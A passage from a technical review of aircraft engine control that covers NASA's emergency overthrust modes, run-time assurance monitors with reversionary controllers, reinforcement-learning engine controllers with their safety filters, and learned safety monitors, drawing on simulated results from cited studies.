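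The benefit also depends on whether an autopilot or a human is flying. Liu and colleagues disabled every control surface, so that only the engines could steer the aircraft. With normal engines, the autopilot became unstable both when levelling off from a descent and when turning, but it completed both manoeuvres with the enhanced modes. A human pilot also struggled to level off with normal engines, and could not stop the oscillations in two of three attempts. But the same pilot completed all six turns, three of them with normal engines, by rolling more gently and letting the altitude vary, and so did not need to accept more engine risk to turn.

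NASA nevertheless continued to work towards more automation. *An Intelligent Propulsion Control Architecture to Enable More Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, by Litt, Sowers and colleagues, describes a later engine control system that coordinates with the flight controls to reduce the pilot's involvement.

### A fixed limit on engine risk

Liu and colleagues set one limit on engine risk in advance and no longer calculated the best risk for each emergency. The limit was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, compared with the normal maximum of 1 in 100,000. Overthrust raises the thrust until the engine reaches a combination of core speed and turbine temperature that corresponds to this limit. Across 180 combinations of flight condition and engine wear, Overthrust gave 10 to 25 per cent more thrust than the normal maximum.

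Over 15 minutes, the limit amounts to a risk of about 0.025 per cent. By the total-risk formula, overthrust is then worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 0.025 percentage points. The system therefore hardly needs an estimate of the situational risk, which McGlynn and colleagues found the hardest number to estimate. But an aircraft facing an almost certain crash cannot exceed the limit, even if a much higher engine risk would give it a better chance.

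The engine's risk still has to be estimated correctly. *Enhanced Engine Performance During Emergency Operation Using a Model-Based Engine Control Architecture* tested two ways of doing this in 200 simulated low-altitude conditions. When the controller inferred turbine inlet temperature from the exhaust sensor, the actual failure risk varied widely around the intended 1 in 1,000. When an onboard engine model estimated the temperature, the risk stayed close to the target. The model was less successful with surge margin. The controller was set to keep at least 7 per cent during rapid acceleration, but the margin fell to about 4.5 per cent.

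## NASA's run-time assurance tests on a simulated turbofan

NASA's emergency modes kept closer to their risk target when an onboard engine model estimated the turbine temperature. NASA engineers also wanted to use such models in normal flight, but doubted that anyone could fully certify the software. In 2014, Wong, Schierman and colleagues proposed run-time assurance for such software in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*. A simple monitor would watch the advanced controller throughout the flight and hand the engine to a conventional controller if something went wrong.

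Certification still relied mostly on exhaustive testing, which Wong and colleagues expected to become too expensive and eventually infeasible as software grew more complex. Mathematical proof might replace some of this testing, but the guarantees for adaptive algorithms were often too weak for safety-critical use. NASA and its industrial partners were nevertheless working on onboard models that tune themselves or learn with neural networks. With run-time assurance, engineers would have to certify only the smaller, simpler programs around this software, although Wong and colleagues still wanted them to check the advanced controller as far as possible.

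### From factory upgrades to flight

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) so that engineers could upgrade control software without shutting down the plant. Factories avoided improving programs that worked, because a mistake could stop production. Running the program on three computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because the two old computers would outvote a single upgraded one, and if engineers upgraded two with a faulty program, the faulty program would win the vote.

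Sha and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that redundant programs produce the same output. Two controllers may give different commands as long as both keep the plant within its specification, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. The specification has a safety part, which rules out states that cause damage or injury, and a performance part, which sets how quickly and accurately the plant responds. A complex controller can improve performance while a simple, trusted unit keeps the plant out of unsafe states.

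Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. Audience members could insert any error into the control program while it ran. They report that these changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

A run-time assurance system for an engine has four main parts:

- an advanced controller, which engineers do not fully trust;
- a monitor, which checks the engine and sometimes the advanced controller's commands;
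- a switch, which decides whose command reaches the fuel valve;
- a reversionary controller, which does the same basic job with fewer features.

Everything except the advanced controller has to meet the full certification standard. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the protection does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the other parts again.

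The controller that a run-time assurance system monitors can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The 2014 trial

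Wong and colleagues tested the method on the C-MAPSS40k engine simulation. Their advanced controller was NASA's thrust controller, which uses a self-tuning Kalman filter. An engine has more health parameters, such as the efficiency and flow capacity of each compressor and turbine, than it has sensors, so no filter can estimate them all. NASA's filter adjusts a smaller set of values, chosen to make its estimates of thrust and other unmeasured quantities as accurate as possible. The reversionary controller was the standard one, which regulates engine pressure ratio (EPR).

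The monitor switched to the standard controller if any of these quantities crossed its limit:

| Quantity | Limit | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Below 4,200 rpm | Sensor |
| Core speed | Below 12,200 rpm | Sensor |
| High-pressure compressor outlet pressure | Below 433 psi | Sensor |
| Fuel flow divided by that pressure | Above 17% | Fuel flow and sensor |
| High-pressure surge margin | Above 15% | Estimate |
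| Low-pressure surge margin | Above 6% | Estimate |

It could also compare six sensor readings with the filter's predictions, and switch if any of them differed by more than 1 per cent.

These comparisons reduced switching between the controllers when Wong and colleagues made the fan-speed sensor read 500 rpm too low in cruise. With only the limits in the table, the monitor switched to the standard controller soon after the throttle moved. It returned to the advanced controller after one second without a violation, then switched back to the standard one about a second later. This continued for most of the run, and the fan speed oscillated. With the comparisons turned on, the monitor returned to the advanced controller only twice.

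Wong and colleagues also reversed a sign in the filter's equations to imitate a programming error. In cruise, without the monitor, the protection logic switched about every ten seconds between its lower limit on fuel and its limit on surge margin. With the monitor, the standard controller took over once the filter's predictions differed from the sensor readings by more than 1 per cent, which soon happened, and it ran the engine for the rest of the test.

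While the advanced controller was controlling the engine, the protection logic used the filter's estimate of surge margin instead of the usual acceleration schedule. This was a weakness in the trial's design because an error in the filter could cause errors in both the controller and the limiter meant to restrain it. In one simulated take-off without the monitor, bad estimates made the maximum permitted fuel flow oscillate.

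Wong and colleagues set the monitor's limits tighter than the protection logic's so that the switch would happen first. But when they moved the throttle as quickly as in a typical take-off, in about 0.15 seconds, the protection logic always took over, so they slowed the movement to 5 seconds for the tests. Reaching a limit during a fast acceleration does not necessarily mean the controller is faulty.

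### Separating safety from performance

In their 2018 study, Schierman and colleagues assigned safety and performance to different parts of the system. The safety-critical part is the protection logic that every commercial engine already has. It runs all the time, whichever controller is in charge, and they saw no need for another safety-critical monitor. The new monitor is performance-critical, meaning it looks for evidence that the advanced controller is not working as it should.

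The monitor needs a standard for judging the advanced controller's performance. Schierman and colleagues proposed calculating in advance how the reversionary controller would perform in each flight condition and storing the results as maps. In flight, for example, the monitor looks up the expected engine pressure ratio and checks that the advanced controller achieves at least that much. If it does not, the reversionary controller takes over.

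The fuel valve can receive a command from the advanced controller, the reversionary controller or the protection logic. Poor performance can be dangerous even if the engine itself is in no danger, because a pilot who does not get the expected thrust may respond wrongly.

### Four simulated take-offs

Schierman and colleagues reviewed past engine malfunctions and found that most involved compressor surge at take-off. Loss of power was another leading cause. They therefore simulated take-offs in which the throttle began to move from ground idle at 5 seconds and reached take-off power at 15 seconds.

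NASA first ran both controllers without faults. Thrust reached 90 per cent of its final value at about 17 seconds with the standard controller and at about 10 seconds with the advanced one. At 10 seconds the throttle had covered only half its travel, so the advanced controller may have had a higher thrust target for the same throttle position as well as a faster response. At full power it also commanded more fuel than the structural limits allowed.

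The engine's surge margin dipped briefly below the 11 per cent limit at about 6 seconds, even though the advanced controller was working correctly. The protection logic was reducing the controller's fuel request at around the same time, but the limiter did not prevent the dip because it restricts core acceleration, which is only a proxy for surge margin. The engine did not surge. A real engine would have had less margin, because the study left out wear, heat transfer into the blades and differences between engines.

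In the second case, the advanced controller suddenly requested much more fuel, several times in a row. Without protection, the compressor would have surged immediately. The protection logic blocked the excess, and the engine behaved almost as it had without the fault. The monitor would therefore miss the fault unless it also checked the controller's fuel requests. Schierman and colleagues suggest checking how large a request is, or how fast it rises, when the protection logic intervenes. They don't give a threshold, and one would be hard to choose because the healthy controller also triggered the protection logic during acceleration and at full power.

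In the third case, the advanced controller slowly reduced the fuel flow from 15 seconds. Surge margin increased and no limit was close to being breached, so the protection logic did not intervene as the engine lost thrust. The monitor switched controllers when EPR fell below 90 per cent of the value expected from the standard controller. Thrust recovered after the switch, which came at about 24 seconds, nine seconds after the fault began.

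In the last case, a filter on the advanced controller's output smoothed rapid increases in fuel and lowered the final amount. The engine accelerated sluggishly but was again in no danger of exceeding a limit. During acceleration the monitor used a stricter test, switching if EPR fell below the standard controller's value at the same moment. It switched at 15 seconds, ten seconds after the throttle started to move and just as the throttle reached take-off power. Schierman and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also compare how steeply EPR rises, which might reveal the fault sooner.

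### Shadow mode

Both times the monitor switched controllers, the engine recovered without a jolt. Schierman and colleagues attribute this to shadow mode, in which the reversionary controller calculates a fuel flow in every cycle even when it is not controlling the engine. When it takes over, its internal values already fit the engine's current state, so it does not start from zero or from a large accumulated error. They report no run without shadow mode, so it is unclear how much shadow mode contributed.

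Sha and colleagues had used a similar step in the opposite direction, to hand control to a new program during an upgrade. The new program first received live data and calculated its outputs, which the system monitored but did not use. It took control only when those outputs had settled.

The two successful handovers were also relatively easy because the faulty controller had supplied too little fuel, which left plenty of surge margin when the reversionary controller added more. A handover is harder when the engine is already approaching a limit. In the 2014 trial, some quantities overshot their limits after the switch because the heavy rotating parts took time to change speed.

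### Thresholds and false alarms

Schierman and colleagues set the threshold at 90 per cent of the expected engine pressure ratio (EPR) to allow for sensor noise, changing conditions and model errors. They thought a threshold of 98 or 99 per cent would cause false alarms.

A 10 per cent drop in engine pressure ratio (EPR) means a larger loss of thrust, because EPR on a stationary aircraft is about 1 even when the engine produces no thrust. If EPR should be 1.5 at take-off, and thrust is roughly proportional to the amount above 1, a monitor with a 90 per cent threshold would switch at 1.35, when the engine had already lost about 30 per cent of its thrust. The FAA's definition of loss of thrust control includes a control system that cannot reach 90 per cent of maximum thrust, which in this example corresponds to an EPR of 1.45. To catch a fault at that point, the threshold would have to be about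 97 per cent, close to the range that Schierman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A monitor can use a tighter threshold if it waits for several bad readings in a row. At 240,000 cycles an hour, if noise pushed a healthy reading past the threshold once in 1,000 cycles, a monitor that reacted to every bad reading would raise 240 false alarms an hour. If it waited for three in a row and the errors were independent, it would raise one false alarm about every 4,200 hours and detect a real fault only 0.03 seconds later. However, noise and model errors often last for many cycles, so the real improvement would be smaller.

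The system also needs a rule for switching back to the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which switch back as soon as the violation ends, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition such as a pilot's decision. Wong and colleagues required one second without a violation. This let the engine recover from two false alarms in one test, before they introduced a programming error, but it also allowed the repeated switching with the faulty fan-speed sensor. They suggest making the switch permanent after a certain number of reversals.

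A false alarm could be hazardous even though the standard controller is safe. If only one engine of a twin-engine aircraft reverted to it at the start of take-off, the two engines would reach 90 per cent thrust about seven seconds apart, going by the times in the fault-free runs. The uneven thrust would pull the aircraft to one side.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

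False alarms can do less harm when the intervention is gentler. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing the controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this approach to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

### Retuning the acceleration limiter

Schierman and colleagues also tried to make the protection logic less restrictive, since it is the safety-critical part. They found that poorly chosen gains made the acceleration limiter slow, so the engine did not accelerate as fast as the schedule allowed.

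They corrected this with iterative feedback tuning, which needs no equations for the engine. In each round, they simulated an acceleration and recorded the gap between the scheduled and actual acceleration. They then ran another simulation with that gap as its target and used the result to work out how to change the limiter's two gains. After 25 rounds, a measure of the squared gap had fallen from 1.85 to 1.01. After 100 rounds it was slightly higher, at 1.05, so they kept the gains from round 25. The integral gain had risen about 3.5-fold.

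The gains were tuned in simulation and would stay fixed in flight. Schierman and colleagues argue that this adds nothing to the certification burden because the structure of the protection logic is unchanged. They report how closely the engine followed the schedule but not how much surge margin was left.

In *Transient Optimization of a Gas Turbine Engine*, Kratz used a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, to adjust the acceleration limit as an engine aged. On a simulated new engine, acceleration time fell from 3.82 to 3.37 seconds. On a simulated half-worn engine, the algorithm chose a more cautious limit. It makes only small changes and moves back towards the original conservative schedule if the engine gets too close to surge. But the learning now takes place inside the protection logic, which has to be trustworthy even if the rest of the software is not.

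### Limits that sensors cannot measure

Schierman and colleagues consider engines well suited to run-time assurance because their limits are few, clearly defined and measurable. Barron Associates, the company that developed the framework NASA tried on engines, had earlier applied it to aircraft flight control, where the boundary between safe and unsafe flight depended on many quantities at once.

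The claim holds for shaft speeds, pressures and exhaust temperature, but not for surge margin, which can only be estimated on a real engine. Surge was nevertheless one of the two dangers that Schierman and colleagues studied. Kratz says that how to measure a compressor's closeness to surge is an open question, and instead used a limit on pressure ratio at each core speed.

In the 2014 trial with the faulty fan-speed sensor, the monitor did not always switch when the true surge margin crossed its limit, because it relied on the filter's estimate of that margin. The estimate came from the same software that the monitor was supposed to check. Comparing the filter's predictions with sensor readings provides better evidence, but it can reveal only errors that affect something the sensors measure.

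Schierman and colleagues avoided this dependence by keeping the acceleration schedule, which needs only core speed and its rate of change. But this also kept the conservatism that NASA had hoped to reduce by estimating surge margin directly.

Measurable limits are also not enough if the engine cannot respond in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but which no controller can stop in time. Engine shafts similarly take time to change speed, so a monitor has to act before the engine reaches a limit. *Koopman-Based Nonlinear Identification and Model Predictive Control of a Turbofan Engine* (2026) notes that conventional limiters act only on the current situation. Switching abruptly between limiters can jolt the fuel flow and may let the engine exceed a limit. The proposed alternative predicts the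 engine's behaviour and adjusts the fuel earlier, but it again depends on a model.

### Hardware faults

The 2018 study assumed that every sensor, actuator and engine part was working correctly. This assumption makes the monitor's task much easier, because any shortfall in performance must come from the software. In service, a damaged fan could also reduce EPR. The monitor would treat the drop as a fault in the advanced controller and switch to the standard one, which would add fuel to restore EPR and might overheat the damaged engine.

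Hardware faults can look like software errors, so Schierman and colleagues recommend a separate hardware monitor that informs the switch. They note that the advanced controller, although it most needs supervision, may sometimes be the better choice after a hardware fault if it can adapt to the damage.

The 2014 fan-speed test was a favourable case because the standard controller regulates EPR without needing fan speed. A fault in a pressure sensor used to calculate EPR, however, could send the same wrong value to the advanced controller's filter, the monitor and the reversionary controller.

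NASA later studied hardware failures on a different propulsion system. In *Reversionary Control Modes for the Mitigation of Failures in a Partially Turboelectric Aircraft Propulsion System*, Simon, Chicatelli and colleagues (2024) studied an airliner whose two turbofans also generate electricity for a fan in the tail. If one generator fails, the tail fan may draw too much power from the other engine and stall its compressor. The control system treats a generator as failed if its load stays below 100 horsepower for three cycles (0.045 seconds). The opposite engine waits ten cycles before supplying extra power, in case the tail fan itself has failed and needs none. The system does not switch back during the failure.

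Simon and colleagues tested this with real electrical machines connected to simulated engines. After one electrical line failed, the original control system kept running until the throttle closed suddenly. A low-pressure compressor then stalled and the test stopped. The new system detected the failure and changed modes. The tests covered only complete failures of one subsystem at a time, and the control software was conventional. They therefore complement the 2018 study, which had faulty software and healthy hardware, but neither covered an adaptive controller on a damaged engine, which combines both problems.

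### Fixed thresholds and estimated risk

Run-time assurance changes what the controller may do during flight, but it does not estimate risk as the York framework would. The monitor only checks whether a value has crossed a threshold. It leaves the advanced controller in charge if EPR is 92 per cent of its expected value and switches if EPR is 89 per cent. It does this whether the aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet or climbing towards a ridge, even though a similar loss of thrust is more likely to cause an accident during the climb.

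Checking against a threshold is simpler than estimating risk. Wong and colleagues expected the code for their checks to be straightforward and easy to certify. A system that estimated risk would also need data on the aircraft's chance of survival, which McGlynn and colleagues largely lacked. A threshold also reflects a judgement about risk, but engineers make that judgement before the flight and reviewers can examine it.

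However, fixed thresholds could conflict with NASA's overthrust mode. A monitor that treats high fan speed as a sign of faulty software could switch to the standard controller and remove the extra thrust when the aircraft needs it. To prevent this, the monitor would need separate limits for emergencies and a reliable way of detecting when to use them.

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches for small drones by basing onboard risk management on the principles of run-time assurance. Auto GCAS has a simpler solution, in which the pilot chooses between a normal setting and one with smaller safety buffers for flying close to the ground.

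## Engine controllers trained by reinforcement learning

NASA's run-time assurance tests used an advanced controller that engineers had designed around an engine model. Other researchers have since trained neural networks to control simulated engines by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. In these simulations, the networks change an engine's speed faster than conventional controllers do, and their developers report that the engine stays within its limits. No such controller appears to have flown on an aircraft engine or been certified by a regulator.

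### State, action and reward

*Wide-Range Variable Cycle Engine Control Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to a variable-cycle engine, which can change the size of its internal air passages in flight and is intended for future fighters. At each step, the network receives the engine's state, which consists of two shaft speeds, two surge margins, the temperature in front of the turbine, and the errors in the three quantities the network controls. Its output, called an action, sets the fuel flow and the areas of two nozzles. The simulator then calculates the engine's next state and a reward.

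The reward is a score for how well the engine follows the throttle. The controller gains 5 points for a fan-speed error below 0.01 per cent and loses 100 for an error of 1 per cent or more. If the engine breaks a limit, the penalty is 500 times the excess, so for a shaft turning at 106 per cent when the limit is 105 per cent, the penalty is 500 × 0.01 = 5 points per step.

Training looks for the actions with the highest total reward over time:

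G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Development of an intelligent jet engine controller* (Mohammad, Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) used a discount factor of 0.99 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With these values, a penalty one second ahead has 61 per cent of its full weight, and one ten seconds ahead has less than 1 per cent. Such a controller would learn almost nothing about blades that overheat ten seconds after a burst of fuel.

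Both studies train two networks together: an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates the total reward that will follow from it. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. It then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Random noise in the actions makes the program try settings it would otherwise miss, including some that would damage a real engine.

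The simulator also gives both networks the exact surge margin as an input, but on a real engine it could only be estimated.

### Results on two simulated engines

Mohammad and colleagues simulated the General Electric J85, a small single-shaft turbojet. Their network controlled the fuel flow, and they compared it with a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller with the usual protection logic. The target speed rose from 67 to 100 per cent after 20 seconds and fell back after 40.

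| Manoeuvre | PI controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration at sea level | 4.37 s | 2.62 s |
| Deceleration at sea level | 4.30 s | 3.75 s |
| Acceleration at 5,000 m, Mach 0.5 | 2.74 s | 1.65 s |
| Deceleration at 5,000 m, Mach 0.5 | 8.20 s | 4.76 s |

The times in the table begin at the change in target. Mohammad and colleagues measured from the start of the simulation, so they report the first acceleration as only 7 per cent faster when it was 40 per cent faster.

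The learned controller gained some of this speed by reducing surge margin. During the sea-level acceleration, the margin fell from 0.62 to 0.28 with the learned controller and to 0.32 with the conventional one. Mohammad and colleagues report that it stayed within safe limits, but they wrongly present the larger reduction as a safety benefit, when a smaller margin leaves the engine closer to surge. Their printed reward formula has a similar error, because it penalises a surge margin above its limit instead of below it. If the program used the same formula, training would have encouraged the controller to reduce the margin.

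The comparison also favours the learned controller because only the conventional one had protection logic. Qin, Pan and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Output-Based Limit Protection Strategy for Turbofan Engine Propulsion Control with Output Constraints* that this logic is inherently conservative and may slow the engine's response, because it can switch to a limiter even when the engine is not about to exceed a limit. Some of the 40 per cent advantage could disappear if the learned controller were subject to the same limiters.

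The variable-cycle controller also responded faster than a conventional controller, reducing response time by an average of 44 per cent at sea level and 45 per cent at 10 kilometres and Mach 0.9, with similar overshoot. At sea level, both controllers kept the turbine below 1,750 K and the surge margins above 5 per cent.

The training method restricted this network to settings within 30 per cent of a benchmark that a second network had learned from the conventional controller's outputs. With the restriction, training took about a third as long. But the band is not a safety limit, because it lets the network set a fuel flow of 1.3 kilograms per second when the benchmark is 1.0, whether or not the compressor can tolerate it.

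### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Suppose the pilot pushes the throttle forward and the variable-cycle controller can accelerate the engine in two ways. The figures in this example are invented, but the scoring uses the published weights. For simplicity, it omits discounting and the other terms.

| | Cautious acceleration | Fast acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a fan-speed error of at least 1% | 100 | 60 |
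| Cost of the error, at 100 points per step | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Steps with the core at 107% | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of the overspeed, at 10 points per step | 0 | 200 |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 6,200 |

The fast acceleration scores better even though it exceeds the 105 per cent limit, so training would favour it. To reverse the ranking, engineers would have to raise the penalty weight from 500 to more than 10,000. Another manoeuvre might need an even higher weight, and a very high weight can make the controller sluggish.

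Even a suitable penalty weight affects the network only during training. Suppose the final network always keeps the core below 104.5 per cent in the simulator, but the core of a real engine runs one percentage point faster with the same fuel and reaches 105.5 per cent. The network receives the higher speed as an input and may reduce the fuel if its training included similar states, but the penalty no longer applies and nothing else enforces the limit.

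A common refinement, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while the controller breaks limits more than an agreed amount and lowering it otherwise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, point out that the method corrects violations only after they happen and can make the controller oscillate or overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports an improved version with up to 74 per cent fewer violations.

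The agreed amount of violation is usually a total over a whole run. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) object in *NLBAC* that this does not ensure safety in each state, even though a single violation can be irreversible. An engine could stay within its limits for nearly all of a flight and still surge in a fraction of a second.

### Correcting each command

A filter between the network and the fuel valve can enforce a limit during operation. One common type uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the engine is within the limit and zero at the limit. For a core-speed limit of 105 per cent, *h* is 105 − N, where N is the current speed. The filter passes on the fuel flow closest to the network's request that satisfies:

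rate of change of N ≤ k · (105 − N)

With *k* set to 2 per second, the core may accelerate by 4 percentage points per second at 103 per cent speed, but only by 1 point per second at 104.5 per cent. If the network's fuel flow would accelerate the core by 3 points per second at 104.5 per cent, the filter reduces the fuel until the rate is 1 point per second. The core approaches the limit more and more slowly and does not cross it.

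To find the right fuel flow, the filter needs a model of how fuel affects acceleration. If the core accelerates 1 point per second faster than the model predicts, its speed settles at 105 + 1/2 = 105.5 per cent. A larger *k* would reduce this error but let the core approach the limit faster. A filter for surge margin would depend on a model even more, since it would also have to estimate the margin.

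The command must also directly affect the rate of change of *h*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a limit on an object's position when the controller can set only its acceleration. No command can change the object's velocity instantly, so the simple filter cannot work and engineers need a more elaborate one. An engine has the same problem if its fuel valve responds slowly, because a new command then changes the fuel flow, and with it the core's acceleration, only after a delay.

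A filter that enforces limits can also change how the controlled system responds. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) reports a flight-control simulation in which the original controller exceeded its pitch-rate limits. Adding a filter kept the pitch rate within limits and the aircraft still reached its target, but the aircraft's response changed significantly while the filter was active. Training a network without the filter would not expose it to this altered response.

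One solution is to train the network with the restriction in place. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this with a shield that removes unsafe actions before the controller can choose them, both in training and in use. Because the shield's limits are separate from the reward, a badly chosen reward weight cannot weaken them, but they still depend on correctly predicting which actions are safe.

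### Keeping the existing protection logic

The learned controller could instead replace only the throttle controller, with the certified limiters still between it and the valve. In the example, the core-speed limiter would take over when its fuel-flow command became the lowest, whatever the network had learned. Engineers already know how to certify this arrangement, and it needs no model of the network. But it is conservative in the way Qin and colleagues describe, and it would not stop the network from giving too little thrust while the engine was within every limit.

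A filter could act before the limiters so that they rarely have to intervene, and a penalty could train the network to avoid triggering either. The penalty would then affect performance, and safety would depend on the limiters.

Predictive control, which uses an engine model to plan fuel changes, can keep an engine within its limits without reinforcement learning. In *Koopman-Based Nonlinear Identification and Model Predictive Control of a Turbofan Engine*, the controller kept a simulated engine's turbine temperature below 1,700 K and its acceleration within a set limit during a large transient. Its temperature predictions were off by 12.3 K on average, so a real engine would need a safety margin below the true limit. Each calculation typically took 1.25 milliseconds, well within the 15-millisecond cycle of NASA's simulated controller, though a certified flight computer might be slower. A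 learned controller therefore has to do more than respond faster than a PI controller.

### Frozen controllers and learning on the engine

The J85 and variable-cycle controllers learned in simulation before their tests. Engineers can freeze a network trained this way and test the exact version that will fly. If the network keeps learning, each update produces an untested controller, and regulators treat such networks differently from frozen ones.

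Kratz's program, which adjusts the acceleration limit as an engine ages, is meant to learn in service. It chooses among ten schedules, from conservative to aggressive. After an acceleration, it can move to a more conservative schedule, move to a more aggressive one, or stay. It earns 1 point for a faster response and loses 3 for a slower one. It loses 5 for exceeding the pressure-ratio limit, but if the engine is already over the limit and the change brings it closer to safety, it earns 3 instead. On the simulated new engine, the program settled on the seventh schedule. When Kratz changed the model to a half-worn engine, the program moved back to the sixth, and acceleration time rose from 3.68 to 3.76 seconds.

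The program learns that a schedule is too aggressive when an acceleration exceeds the limit. It also chooses at random 5 per cent of the time, so if the three options are equally likely, about one acceleration in 60 leads to a random step towards a more aggressive schedule. Kratz's limit is a pressure ratio chosen to leave some distance from surge, so exceeding it slightly need not cause a surge if that distance is large enough. Kratz suggests confining the learning to special training periods under controlled conditions.

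Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on real piston engines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines* (2025) describes a controller that was trained offline and then run on a 4.5-litre engine using a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. The controller stayed within its constraints and needed a sixth of the computing time of predictive control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025), Bedei, Koch and colleagues let a controller learn on a single-cylinder test engine, where it adapted to fuel with more ethanol. A separate program monitored safety in real time.

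Learning on a test bench is much safer than learning on an aircraft, because engineers can stop the engine. Piston engines also have no compressor surge like a turbofan's. For turbine engines, the evidence from the J85 and variable-cycle studies depends on the simulator. Mohammad and colleagues leave real-time use and robustness tests to future work. The simulator's numerical accuracy may also matter. *Modelling and quantifying numerical integration errors in deep reinforcement learning for propulsion dynamics* (Bajrami and Bajrami, 2026) examines how it affects both training and the resulting controller.

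### Training the monitor

Reinforcement learning can also train the monitor that decides when to replace an untrusted controller. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer trained such a monitor in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The monitor could stop the rotors and open a parachute, which ended the flight. Without the monitor, random winds would have blown the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights.

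The monitor lost 1 point if the drone left the box and a smaller amount, α, if it opened the parachute. If the parachute reliably keeps the drone inside, opening it gives a better expected score when the probability of leaving exceeds α. With α at 0.1, the monitor would keep the parachute closed at a risk of up to 10 per cent. Unlike NASA's monitors, it therefore weighs risk.

At first the monitor opened the parachute in every training flight. Each flight had hundreds or thousands of steps, and one random choice to open the parachute ended it. Even at a 0.5 per cent chance per step, 99 per cent of 1,000-step flights would end this way, leaving the monitor almost no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training it on flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The trained monitor consistently achieved a better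 balance than the rule between keeping the drone inside and avoiding unnecessary parachute openings.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained monitors that switch between an untrusted controller and a backup, using the untrusted one as much as possible without endangering simulated aircraft. A common method simulates the next few seconds and switches to the backup if they look unsafe, but by then the backup may be unable to recover. Switching whenever the aircraft leaves the states from which the backup can recover is safe, but it rules out some safe uses of the untrusted controller. In most of the scenarios tested, the learned monitor used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing methods did.

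Run-time assurance allows an unverified controller because engineers can verify the monitor. The objection to a learned monitor is that engineers would have to verify another neural network instead of the controller, and penalizing the monitor in training for missing a danger guarantees no more than the same penalty did for the controller.

Lazarus and colleagues accept this and avoid deep networks. Their monitor computes two weighted sums of nine quantities, such as speed, wind and distance to the edge. One sum is for continuing and the other is for opening the parachute. An engineer can inspect all 18 weights, which is far easier than checking a deep network, but the evidence that the weights are good enough still comes from simulated flights.

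Miller and colleagues change the rewards so that the best possible switching policy is provably safe if its total reward is at least zero. The proof applies to the best policy for the modelled system, so engineers would still have to show that training had found that policy and that the model matched the engine.

The definition of failure also matters. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) trains the protection system itself, which limits how far a pilot's commands can push an aircraft. In one test the aircraft exceeded its pitch-rate limit, but this did not count as a failure because it lasted less than two seconds. That allowance could be too long for an engine, because a surge can remove most of its thrust in 0.2 seconds.

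A learned monitor would be easier to accept in the performance role of Schierman and colleagues' design, because its mistakes could not disable the protection logic, although they could still leave a pilot without thrust during take-off.

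## Monitoring a controller that needs time to recover from a fault

A run-time monitor replaces a controller when the engine gets too close to a limit or performs worse than it should. Both can happen while an adaptive controller is working properly, because it needs time to identify the engine fault. A monitor that reacts at once may shut the controller off just before it would have recovered. *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates for Runtime Assurance of Adapting Controllers* (Alireza Shojaei, June 2026) proposes a monitor that gives the controller a deadline, which engineers calculate from its recovery times in earlier trials.

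### Why adaptation can look like failure

Suppose a damaged fuel valve delivers 0.8 kilograms per second when the controller commands 1.0. It may be delivering 80 per cent of every command, or 0.2 less than every command. Both faults produce the same flow while the command stays at 1.0, so the controller has to vary the command to tell them apart. At 1.5, for example, the first fault gives 1.2 and the second 1.3. The difference matters when the pilot closes the throttle. A command of 0.3 would produce 0.24 with the first fault but only 0.1 with the second, which might put out the flame.

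Control engineers call this variation excitation. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) makes sufficient excitation one of the checks a new model must pass before the controller uses it. If an actuator is pushing the wrong way, the controller doesn't need to add a disturbance, because its first normal correction increases the error.

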